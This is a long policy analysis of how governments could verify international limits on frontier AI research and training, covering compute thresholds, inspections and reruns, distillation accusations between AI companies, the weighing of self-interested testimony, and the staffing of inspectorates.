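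A team might learn to train a protein model with a third less compute. The method might also work on a general-purpose model, but the team may not know until somebody tries it. Two analysts could agree on every fact about the code and still disagree about whether it is a violation. Neither could assign a likelihood ratio, because they have not settled what counts as a violation. A compute threshold has a definite meaning, even if compliance with it may be hard to measure.

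*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) deliberately leaves open which research to ban and asks how governments could check a ban wherever they draw the line. One obstacle is that the forbidden work may need very little hardware. On this point Scher relies on *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which studied 36 innovations used in pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, came from experiments on one machine with eight older chips, together less than a tenth as fast as a single H100. Those experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 1/250 of the amount at which the MIRI draft starts to require monitoring.

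That draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so researchers could have developed half of Barnett's innovations on hardware that would be legal and unmonitored. Scher regards a cluster of eight as effectively undetectable. A search is therefore about equally likely to find nothing whether or not such clusters exist, which means that finding nothing has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

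The estimate of one half could be too high or too low. Barnett counted the compute reported in published papers, which leaves out most failed experiments, and could not include the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI. But researchers working under a cap would use compute more sparingly. The capacity of the hardware behind a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year, and if that trend continues, the median innovation of 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s. Scher adds that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a covert team would eventually want a bigger cluster. Inspectors are more likely to catch the team at that stage than when it first has the idea.

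Scher catalogs 28 mechanisms for checking a research ban.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Rewards for whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organizations that do similar work | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, filters on what users ask models to do |
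| Spread of dangerous tools | 3 | Security for models, algorithms and data |

Five of the 28 measures, such as public statements by leaders that they will not tolerate cheating, are not verification in the usual sense. The rest vary widely in how well they would separate the guilty from the innocent. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a failed test should change an analyst's judgment very little. An unexplained jump in a model's abilities justifies a closer look but does not prove a violation, because researchers cannot yet predict a model's abilities well from its training.

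The MIRI draft's proposal to check monitored training runs for unfamiliar methods looks more promising. A covert team that had found a better algorithm on a few hidden chips would be tempted to use it on a large cluster, and nearly all large clusters would be monitored. Honest developers would rarely submit such a method under a research ban, so finding one would be strong evidence of banned research. Requiring every organization doing related work to register its research plans could also make violations clearer, because an unregistered experiment would itself be a breach and the researchers couldn't easily claim to have misunderstood which work was banned.

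### When AI systems do the research

Some of these mechanisms work because human experts are scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and say that the people critical to frontier development probably number in the hundreds. Inspectors could interview them, track their employment and notice if dozens disappeared.

Suppose a covert project would have to recruit 200 known researchers, and a check of everyone's employment would reveal this 80% of the time. If the check also raises a false alarm in 5% of honest countries, a clean result is 20% likely with a project and 95% likely without one. A clean result would then lower the probability of a project from 5% to about 1%. Now suppose that AI systems do most of the work, so the project needs only ten people and the check would reveal it only 10% of the time. The same clean result would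 lower the probability only from 5% to 4.7%, but an analyst who kept using the old likelihood ratio would still put it at about 1%.

This change was well under way by late 2026. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues wrote that existing AI systems did not obviously seem able to advance such research much. In June 2026 Scher expected AI to be doing a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. By December AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories and doing a growing share of their research. People still mattered, so watching them was still of some use, but a small team could do work that had once needed a large one. Inspectors can follow a researcher's career, and a foreign government can offer a researcher's family asylum, but neither method works on copies of an AI system.

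Automated research also makes the distinction between training and inference less useful for judging compliance. An AI system designing a better training algorithm is running inference, just as it does when it helps a customer write a letter. A perfect power detector would correctly label both as inference, so an inspector who treated all inference as permitted would miss the violation. Scher suggests running automated filters over what users ask and what models produce, as many companies already do for other kinds of misuse. But users can disguise their requests, and the filters work only on chips that inspectors know about.

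Monitoring AI systems has one advantage over monitoring scientists, because governments can record everything a model does without raising the same legal and moral objections. Secret data centers would still be a problem, and Scher considers them the hardest one. Once AI can do the research, computing capacity is the only scarce resource a covert project still needs. Researchers disagree about how far a shortage of compute for experiments would slow automated research, so it is unclear how much a covert project would need.

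### Checking what operators declare

If outside observation is so poor at distinguishing forbidden from permitted work, inspectors can ask operators to declare what their chips have been doing and then test the declaration. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, favor this approach partly because classifying work without declarations is very difficult even when nobody is hiding anything. For example, a month of full power use, which is consistent with almost any account of a data center's work, may still contradict a declaration that half the chips were switched off.

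*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the task in two. Inspectors first confirm that the declared work took place as described and complied with the rules, and then that no undeclared work took place. For the first part, an operator would record the code, data and resulting model for each job. Inspectors would pick pieces of the work at random, rerun them on a small cluster that both sides have secured, and compare the results. For the second part, inspectors would account for the chips' time and search for undeclared chips.

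Suppose a cheating operator has falsified 5% of the pieces and inspectors rerun 60 of them. The inspectors have about a 96% chance of finding at least one mismatch. If honest pieces fail to match only once in a thousand times, an honest operator has about a 6% chance of producing at least one. A mismatch therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 16 and raises the probability of cheating from a prior of 5% to about 46%, enough to justify rerunning many more pieces. If all 60 match, the probability falls from 5% to about 0.2%. Unlike the monthly reports at the start of this section, this test can clear an honest operator as well as expose a cheating one.

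The result depends heavily on how often an honest operator's work fails to match. AI chips do not always produce identical results when they repeat a calculation, and inspectors would need to control for this. If the mismatch rate for each piece of honest work were one in a hundred instead of one in a thousand, an honest operator would have a 45% chance of at least one mismatch, and the likelihood ratio would fall from 16 to about 2.

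Good declarations also limit what could remain hidden. Harack and colleagues point out that a country's compute is finite, so a covert project can't have used any chip-hour that inspectors account for. If a country has a million known chips and inspectors can account for 98% of their time, the unexplained time is equivalent to 20,000 chips running continuously. That is still a large cluster, but analysts could not get such a bound from satellite images. The bound does not cover chips the country made or bought in secret.

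Much of this system does not exist yet. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several unsolved problems, including how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial rerun. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data center computing today, but could probably do so after about five years of serious effort. Their estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. It is more plausible for rules about training than for rules about research, because rerunning code can show that the declared program ran, but someone must still decide whether that program was forbidden.

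### What the checks reveal to a rival

Declarations and reruns require access, and states have often refused access for reasons unrelated to cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that for a deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would gain by breaking the deal to exploit what it learned. If no level of access meets both conditions, there will be no deal, even when both sides would be better off with one.

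A simplified version of their first condition is

*(p + d(1 − p)) × S ≥ p × G − c*.

Here *p* is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and *d* is the chance of detection if it does not. *S* is what the cheater loses when the deal collapses, *G* is the gain from having the weapon, and *c* is the cost of the effort. With invented values of 10% for *p*, 10 for *S*, 60 for *G* and 1 for *c*, *d* must be at least 44% per period for the deal to hold. If satellites and spies achieve only 20%, the monitored side must let inspectors in. It will refuse if the inspectors would learn enough to make an attack or an arms race against it much more likely to succeed.

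Coe and Vaynman's model allows for missed violations but assumes that an honest state never looks guilty. That assumption fails for dual-use chips, which makes the bargain harder. If honest states had a 5% chance per period of losing the deal through a false alarm, they would gain less from staying honest, and the required detection rate in the example would rise from 44% to 50%.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case of an innocent refusal. After the 1991 Gulf War, Saddam Hussein's government obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow it. The government was not hiding weapons programs, but its obstruction kept inspectors from establishing that. If a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 95% of the time and an innocent one 80% of the time, obstruction has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.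 Britain also resisted general arms inspections between the world wars because it feared exposing its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period covered large warships, which other navies could count through espionage.

Under an AI agreement, even reports that give only a verdict on compliance could leak secrets if there were enough of them. Daley notes that a series of such reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that a rival could store the data until it has better AI to analyze it. He therefore wants monitoring to have "filterability", which means that the system can separate evidence of compliance from everything else and the inspected party can check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement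 against a determined state.

In the meantime, parties may settle for less access at their most sensitive sites. The MIRI draft allows these sites to rely more on automated checks and admit fewer foreign inspectors. A government that planned to cheat would have a reason to do the forbidden work there, so a clean report from a military data center should reassure analysts less than one from a commercial site that inspectors can enter freely.

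## Weighing what AI companies say about their rivals

A government may have to rely on what companies report where inspectors cannot go. Developers, chip makers and cloud providers hold records that satellites cannot supply, but they also compete with or sell to the organizations they describe. Analysts will raise false alarms if they accept every accusation, but if they dismiss all companies as biased, they will miss violations that nobody else could have seen.

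A developer that sells access to its models keeps logs of customers' requests. If a foreign laboratory misuses that access, the only other record may be the laboratory's own. Chip makers know what they shipped and sometimes check where it went. Epoch AI mentions a broker whose $120 million order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff. Companies also employ most of the people who can interpret such records, and may lend some of them to governments. But the companies' monitoring is far from complete, so a company may report no misuse because it didn't detect any. In Senate testimony, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) described companies' efforts to detect misuse as having "mixed success", partly because stricter checks make a product harder to use.

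| Company | What it can see | What it stands to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Requests to its own models | Gains if governments restrict a rival |
| Chip seller | Orders, deliveries and some customers' sites | Loses sales if governments restrict its customers |
| Cloud provider | Who rents its chips and how heavily they use them | Loses income if a customer is banned |
| Accused developer | Its own training data and code | Loses access to chips, models or markets if governments believe the accusation |

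### Accusations of copying

The closest existing parallel to an accusation under an AI agreement is a series of American claims of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the leading American companies forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models. Distillation would matter under an AI agreement because it could give a laboratory abilities that its permitted training runs would not have produced.

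OpenAI's case against DeepSeek began in 2024, when security researchers at Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to the legal website Just Security. When DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but did not publish it. OpenAI at first raised the matter privately. In February 2026 it sent Congress a memo that, according to Taipei Times (2026), accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American work and of using new methods to avoid detection. DeepSeek had partly answered the charge in its revised R1 paper of September 2025. It acknowledged that the web pages it collected to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not sought them out.

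Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. It attributes over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified the laboratories with high confidence from internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, the observations of other companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The post contains totals and a paraphrased sample prompt, but no logs that an outsider could check. It also argues that the findings strengthen the case for export controls on chips, a policy Anthropic already supported.

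In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepted Anthropic's counts and asked how much difference the exchanges could have made. DeepSeek's 150,000 would have had a negligible effect. The other two laboratories' exchanges could contain 150 to 400 billion tokens, which could noticeably improve a model. That is 7 to 20 times the size of a dataset used in one stage of training Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. Lambert still doubted that distillation was crucial to the Chinese laboratories' abilities, whereas Anthropic claimed that their advances depended on it "in significant part". Lambert has a stake too, since Olmo's developers also train on text that other models generate.

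Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, although it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Lambert attributes this to DeepSeek being the Chinese AI company Americans know best. An official who remembered only "DeepSeek" and "16 million" would overstate DeepSeek's share about 110-fold.

In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable became public on July 1 and K3 on July 15, which would have left two weeks to train a new model. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, also judged that Fable probably had no effect on K3. The dates don't rule out that Moonshot distilled older models, or that it collected Fable's answers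 to train a later model.

In September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory against six Chinese companies. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory calls distillation the core of their development strategy and repeats the claim about Fable and K3. None of the six responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless and also said that distillation is common practice everywhere, including in the United States, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Only the first of these defenses denies the conduct. The published figures cannot settle how much the companies depend on distillation. By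 October Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but neither its disclosures nor the advisory measured how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

### The dispute over smuggled chips

An accusation can be right in its main point even if its details are wrong. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the US government to tighten a planned rule on chip exports. Anthropic's *Securing America's Compute Advantage* refers to documented smuggling worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and says some smugglers had hidden processors in false pregnancy bellies or packed them with live lobsters. Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, answered that Anthropic was telling "tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics", Fortune reported. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics,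 AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* reported that Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition.

Journalists traced both anecdotes to real events. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* describes a woman caught in 2022 with about 200 processors in a false belly, and two men caught in 2023 with graphics chips and lobsters. But the processors were CPUs, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Wccftech, which had covered such incidents, says in *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters* that they mostly involved consumer hardware. The anecdotes therefore provided almost no evidence about the servers used for AI.

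Nvidia responded to the anecdotes but mostly didn't address the larger claim about smuggling. Later indictments and Epoch's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents suggest that this claim, if anything, understated the problem. An analyst who judged the exchange by its most memorable detail would have sided with Nvidia and underestimated the smuggling.

### How much to discount an accusation

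Suppose a source makes an accusation in 90% of the cases where a violation has occurred and in 5% of those where none has. Its accusation has a likelihood ratio of 18, which raises a 5% prior probability of a violation to 49%. Now suppose the source gains from accusing rivals and accuses them in 30% of the cases where no violation has occurred. The ratio falls to 3, and the accusation raises the prior only to 14%.

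Even a source that would accuse its rival no matter what has a ratio of 1, so its accusation leaves the probability at 5%. An accusation would lower the probability only if the source accused innocent rivals more often than guilty ones, yet some people treat a self-interested accusation as a sign of innocence.

Denials should be weighed the same way. If 95% of guilty companies and 99% of innocent ones would deny a charge, a denial has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and changes almost nothing. Statements against a company's own interest can be much stronger evidence. If a chip seller would report only 40% of the customers who divert chips, because it wants to keep their business, but would wrongly report just 1% of honest customers, its report has a likelihood ratio of 40. That would raise the probability that a customer is diverting chips from 5% to 68%.

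Nobody knows whether the rate of false accusations is 5% or 30%. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, reportedly banned its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023, and as of August 2026 Anthropic had not accused it of distillation, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*. If ByteDance obeyed the ban, Anthropic was not accusing Chinese laboratories indiscriminately. But an accuser with a 5% rate would spare an innocent company 95% of the time, and one with a 30% rate would spare it 70% of the time, so the ByteDance case favors the lower rate by a ratio of only about 1.4. To tell the two rates apart, analysts would need a long list of accusations that were later shown to be true or false.

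### When several accusers are one source

If each accusation is three times as likely when a company has broken the agreement as when it hasn't, three independent accusations have a combined likelihood ratio of 27 and would raise the probability of a violation from 5% to 59%. If two of the accusers are only repeating the first, the combined ratio is still 3, and the probability rises only to 14%.

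The distillation accusations spread partly by repetition. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in February 2026. In April, Toner cited reports by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in her testimony. Mahmood, testifying to a House committee the same month, also cited company reports and stated as fact that DeepSeek distilled an American model to create R1. In a White House memo later that month, Kratsios accused China of industrial-scale campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In May, Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that calls for tighter chip controls and a law against distillation attacks, cited the memo and statements by OpenAI and Google. To the extent that the memo relied on what companies had told the government, Anthropic was citing its own evidence.

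Counting all of this as a single observation would be equally wrong. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic keep separate logs, and if each found the same laboratory in its own records before they shared their findings, analysts have three observations. Analysts therefore need to know whether each company made its finding before hearing from the others. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, and a company that searches its logs for suspicious addresses on Anthropic's list may find them even if Anthropic has attributed them to the wrong laboratory. Anthropic could easily make that mistake because, by its own account, the services that resell access to Claude mix distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests.

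The agencies behind the September advisory may have had their own intelligence, since their statement that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness" goes beyond what a company could see in its logs. But the counts of exchanges and tokens probably came from the companies. Governments also have interests. ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) notes that the advisory appeared shortly before planned talks between Trump and Xi.

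### The economics of interested testimony

*Strategic Information Transmission*, a 1982 economics paper by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, examines how much a decision-maker can learn from someone who wants a different decision, when that person can make claims without effort or penalty and nobody can check them. In the paper's standard example, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, which could stand for how seriously a rival is cheating. The government wants its response to equal that number, but the company wants a response higher by an amount *b*.

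The company cannot credibly report the exact number, because it would always gain by exaggerating and the government knows this. It can credibly report only a range. Each range must be longer than the one below it by 4*b*, so the number of ranges, *N*, has to satisfy

*2N(N − 1)b < 1*.

If *b* is 0.1, the company can convey at most whether the number is below or above 0.3. The government responds with the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the number is exactly 0.3, the company would like a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it gains nothing by reporting the wrong range. If *b* is 0.25 or more, only one range is possible, so the government learns nothing.

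The lower range is also shorter, so a report that a rival's cheating is minor is more informative than a report that it is serious. In reality, companies that lie may be caught and lose credibility, which should make their claims more informative than in the model. The model better describes an undocumented claim such as "we have seen large-scale copying."

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), studied people who can withhold evidence but cannot forge it. Suppose a company wants officials to believe it has seen many suspicious exchanges, and its logs could show ten million, one million or none. A company with ten million will publish its logs. Officials will then infer that a silent company has at most one million, so a company with one million will also publish, to show that it has more than none. Officials can then conclude that a company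 that stays silent has nothing to show. This reasoning requires officials to know that the company holds such logs and what it wants them to believe, and it weakens if the company has an innocent reason for silence, such as its customers' privacy.

Milgrom and Roberts also showed that competition between interested parties can protect a less shrewd decision-maker. This requires that, for every mistaken decision, at least one informed party would prefer the correct decision and can prove the relevant facts. The smuggling dispute came fairly close to meeting this condition, since Anthropic and Nvidia wanted opposite policies. Nvidia had sales records but did not use them to refute the larger claim. That is mild evidence that the records could not refute it, although a seller may not know where its chips go after a resale.

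The distillation dispute is much further from meeting these conditions. The American developers share an interest in restricting Chinese rivals, so adding another of them to the debate does not add an opposing side. The accused laboratories, if innocent, want to prove it, but the best proof would be their training data, which is among their most valuable secrets. Competition between companies would therefore be more useful to an agreement if a neutral body could examine such data in confidence.

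### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics are similarly skeptical when companies warn about AI itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require leading developers to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to its own advantage. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

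Part of Sacks's argument can be tested without knowing anyone's motives. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection that a proposed cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP is about a hundredth of the compute of leading models, so smaller developers would bear costs that rich ones can easily afford. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million at 40% utilization and $2 an hour for each H100. A well-funded startup could pay that and so be covered by the rules, which gives the objection some force, but raising the cutoff would address it. In October Sacks had written that some ideas in what he called an "Anthropic-written" bill could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

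There are good reasons to think that some warnings are sincere. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic along with its competitors. The company has also given up some business. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic in the Senate, said that since September 2025 it had refused to serve majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. Refusing customers is harder to fake than a statement, but it is only moderate evidence of sincerity, because the lost sales may be small compared with what Anthropic would gain from restrictions on Chinese rivals. Sacks is a technology investor, so his claims should also be discounted for self-interest.

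One can also distrust the companies' proposals and still take the danger seriously. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules. A developer that sincerely fears a danger may publish the same warning as one that only wants to burden its rivals, so analysts can learn little from the warning itself and should look at the evidence behind it.

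### Checking a company's claim

An agreement could require a company to hand over the underlying records before its accusation is considered. Anthropic's totals, for example, would be much stronger evidence if a technical secretariat could examine the logs, with customers' names removed, and check whether some of the traffic came from a reseller's other clients. The secretariat would need records from the whole period, because a company that chose which logs to share could make ordinary use look like a campaign.

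The accuser should declare its interests, including whether it competes with the accused and which policies it is lobbying for. But disclosure can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had advisers help other people estimate the value of coins in a jar. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. Those who had to disclose this exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. A declaration of interest is therefore useful mainly as a reason to ask for better evidence.

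The accused should see the specific charge and have time to answer it. Because Kratsios had named two models, Moonshot's employee could point to two dates that anyone could check. If the charge had been vague, the employee could only have denied it in general terms. The September advisory works against this safeguard by recommending that companies secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web points out that an innocent customer would then receive worse answers without knowing it, and so could not object.

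Finally, people with no stake in the result should repeat the analysis. They could stage distillation campaigns against a cooperating developer, much as the parties could stage hidden training runs to test their monitoring. They could then mix the campaign traffic with that of ordinary customers who use the model just as heavily. The share of those customers flagged by the developer's method would help analysts estimate its rate of false accusations.

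Outsiders can also examine a suspected copy if its developer has published it. Some Chinese models identify themselves as Claude, which Lambert attributes to training on Claude's outputs. Anyone can test a model for this, but the result is ambiguous because a model can also learn to do this from web pages that quote Claude. Researchers could find out how often that happens by training small models on ordinary web text and counting how many identify themselves as Claude.

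## Finding analysts who understand frontier AI

Checking a company's logs or testing a suspected copy of a model requires people who know how large models are trained. Most of them work for the companies that an agreement would restrict. A government or treaty body that cannot hire such people will still have to judge whether companies are complying, and it will make mistakes that more data would not correct.

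### What an analyst has to judge

Suppose inspectors ask why a cluster of 20,000 H100s did so little declared work in 90 days, and the operator answers that the chips ran at 12% utilization. That is ordinary for reinforcement learning but low for pretraining. An analyst who knows only the usual range for large runs, 30–50%, will suspect an honest reinforcement learning team of hiding most of its work. An analyst who has heard only that utilization is often poor will believe the same answer from a lying operator who was pretraining at 36%. That operator would have finished the declared work in 30 days and had 60 days left for a secret run of up to 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

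Reading code requires similar knowledge. Engineers routinely write their own code to keep chips busy, recover from a broken machine or stop a calculation from becoming unstable. A reviewer looking for forbidden research has to distinguish these changes from one that would achieve the same capability with half the compute. Suppose a skilled reviewer flags 80% of the programs that contain a forbidden method and 10% of the others. A flag then has a likelihood ratio of 8, which raises the probability that a program contains a forbidden method from, say, 5% to about 30%. An unskilled reviewer might flag half of both kinds because half of all programs contain something unfamiliar. That flag has a likelihood ratio of 1 and leaves the probability at 5%, but a supervisor who can't tell the two reviewers apart will give both flags the same weight.

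A team without expertise in frontier AI will base its conclusions mostly on whom it already trusts. It will tend to accept a friendly state's cover story and to mistake a rival's ordinary engineering for deception.

A team with only one expert has a different problem, because the others tend to adopt the expert's opinion and so add no evidence. Suppose each of five analysts is right 70% of the time and the prior probability of a violation is 5%. If all five independently conclude that there was a violation, the probability rises to 78%, but if one reaches that conclusion and the other four follow, it rises only to 11%. The official reading the report sees five signatures either way. Asking everyone to write down a judgment before the expert speaks would reveal the problem, but it would not give the other four the knowledge they lack.

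### Pay and staffing

Andersson Sundén and colleagues compare the pay of inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) with that of senior engineers working on frontier AI. On these figures, the lowest engineer's salary is nearly four times the highest inspector's. Fewer private employers compete for nuclear and chemical inspectors, so their agencies have not had to match such offers. Government AI institutes pay somewhat more than the inspectorates, judging by *Director AISI*, an advertisement for the head of Britain's AI Security Institute, and by a planning figure that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, gives for the institute's American counterpart.

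| Post | Annual pay |
|---|---|
| IAEA or OPCW inspector | $80,000–130,000 |
| Director of the UK AI Security Institute | £100,000–162,500 |
| Technical staff at the American institute (planning figure) | $195,200 |
| Senior engineer in frontier AI | $500,000–3 million |

Some people will accept the lower pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit Britain's AI Security Institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite its salaries. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and has drawn leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It needed special permission from the Civil Service Commission to fill some posts without open competition. The commission granted this because, according to its *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), candidates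 in this field expect to start work about a week after applying, and the government could not find the skills among its existing staff. But the institute mainly tests models that companies hand over, which is different work from inferring what a rival has hidden.

The American institute is much smaller and has had trouble keeping a leader. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run it, then picked someone else while Burns was still going through the hiring process, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports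 that the replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. By November the center still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research.

Intelligence agencies do not publish how many of their analysts could read training code. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence now leads a task force with 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities, but this is little evidence of the analysts' own expertise. Security vetting also slows recruitment, and an engineer who expects to start within a week may take another job before being cleared. In September, the US cybersecurity agency, which is not an intelligence agency, had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

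Specialists in verification are even scarcer. In a report on managing the pace of automated AI research, IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, and calls even that count optimistic.

An agreement might not need many more. In the earlier example of a country with 200 declared facilities, honest operation produced about ten inquiries a month. If each inquiry took two specialists two weeks, ten people could handle them. Fifty specialists paid $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, less than the British institute's budget. The pay scales of international civil servants may therefore be a bigger obstacle than the total cost.

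Treaty bodies also lose the people they have trained. The OPCW limits most professional staff to seven years, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues say this already causes brain drain. In 2023, OPCW members agreed to let the director-general extend the service of up to ten people by up to three years, but could not agree on rehiring former staff. *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy* (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023) records that some delegations feared rehiring would further disadvantage under-represented regions. In March 2025, the OPCW allowed former staff to fill up to 20 posts, normally after a break of at least three years (OPCW, *Amendment of the OPCW Tenure Policy*, 2025).

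A seven-year limit on service might do less harm to technical knowledge in an AI inspectorate, because an engineer's familiarity with training methods would be out of date well before the limit applied. The inspectorate would still lose people who had learned how to question operators and recognize a prepared answer, skills that go out of date more slowly.

### Why secrecy makes the shortage worse

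The inspection procedures that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention adopted in 1997 still largely work, because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI procedures to need continuous revision, since capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. If a specialist's knowledge of current methods loses half its value in each cycle, it retains between 6% and 50% of that value two years after the specialist leaves a laboratory.

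Outsiders cannot easily catch up by reading, because leading companies now disclose much less than OpenAI did in 2020, when it published details of GPT-3's design and training. IFP notes that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has driven much of AI's recent progress, yet people outside the companies poorly understand how progress depends on the scale of this training. Officials learn even less. IFP's study of the American institute's budget describes briefings to policymakers as infrequent and often "sanitized".

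Out-of-date experts are dangerous because they may be confident. Someone who left a laboratory before a more efficient method appeared will overestimate the compute used for a new model, and may conclude that its developer is hiding chips. The same person could also approve code that contains the new method because they have never seen it.

Even a well-staffed institute can lose access to frontier models. The British institute has no legal power to demand models and relies on companies' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and that access resumed after 17 days. An inspectorate with Chinese and American members would be asking for more access than Britain, a close ally, received.

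People from AI companies have current knowledge, but they may own shares in their employer, hope to return to it or have promised to keep its secrets. For example, a former employee might recognize a secret method that their old company uses in a rival's code. Explaining the finding to colleagues might reveal how the old company trains its models, so the colleagues would have to take the judgment on trust.

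Nationality shrinks the pool further. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran required inspectors to come from states that had diplomatic relations with Iran, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). A similar demand for neutral inspectors would be harder to meet for AI, because most people who have recently trained frontier models work for American and Chinese companies.

### Borrowing people from companies

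A secondment, in which a company lends an employee to a government for a limited time, brings in current knowledge quickly. PYMNTS reports that the US Tech Force plans to borrow staff from companies such as Oracle, Palantir and Meta and to guarantee that they can return to their jobs. The guarantee makes recruitment easier but preserves the conflict of interest. An engineer on loan from Meta who helps judge one of Meta's competitors will be working for Meta again when the judgment affects the two companies.

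Cooling-off rules, which restrict the jobs people may take after leaving government, reduce this conflict but make the work less attractive. Suppose an engineer earning $500,000 a year takes a two-year post at $130,000 a year and then has to wait a year before returning to industry. With no other income that year, the engineer gives up $1.24 million over the three years. The inspectorate could pay the engineer during the waiting year, but their knowledge would still become more outdated. Britain already has such rules for officials, and in November 2026 the Civil Service Commission published recommendations for modernizing them.

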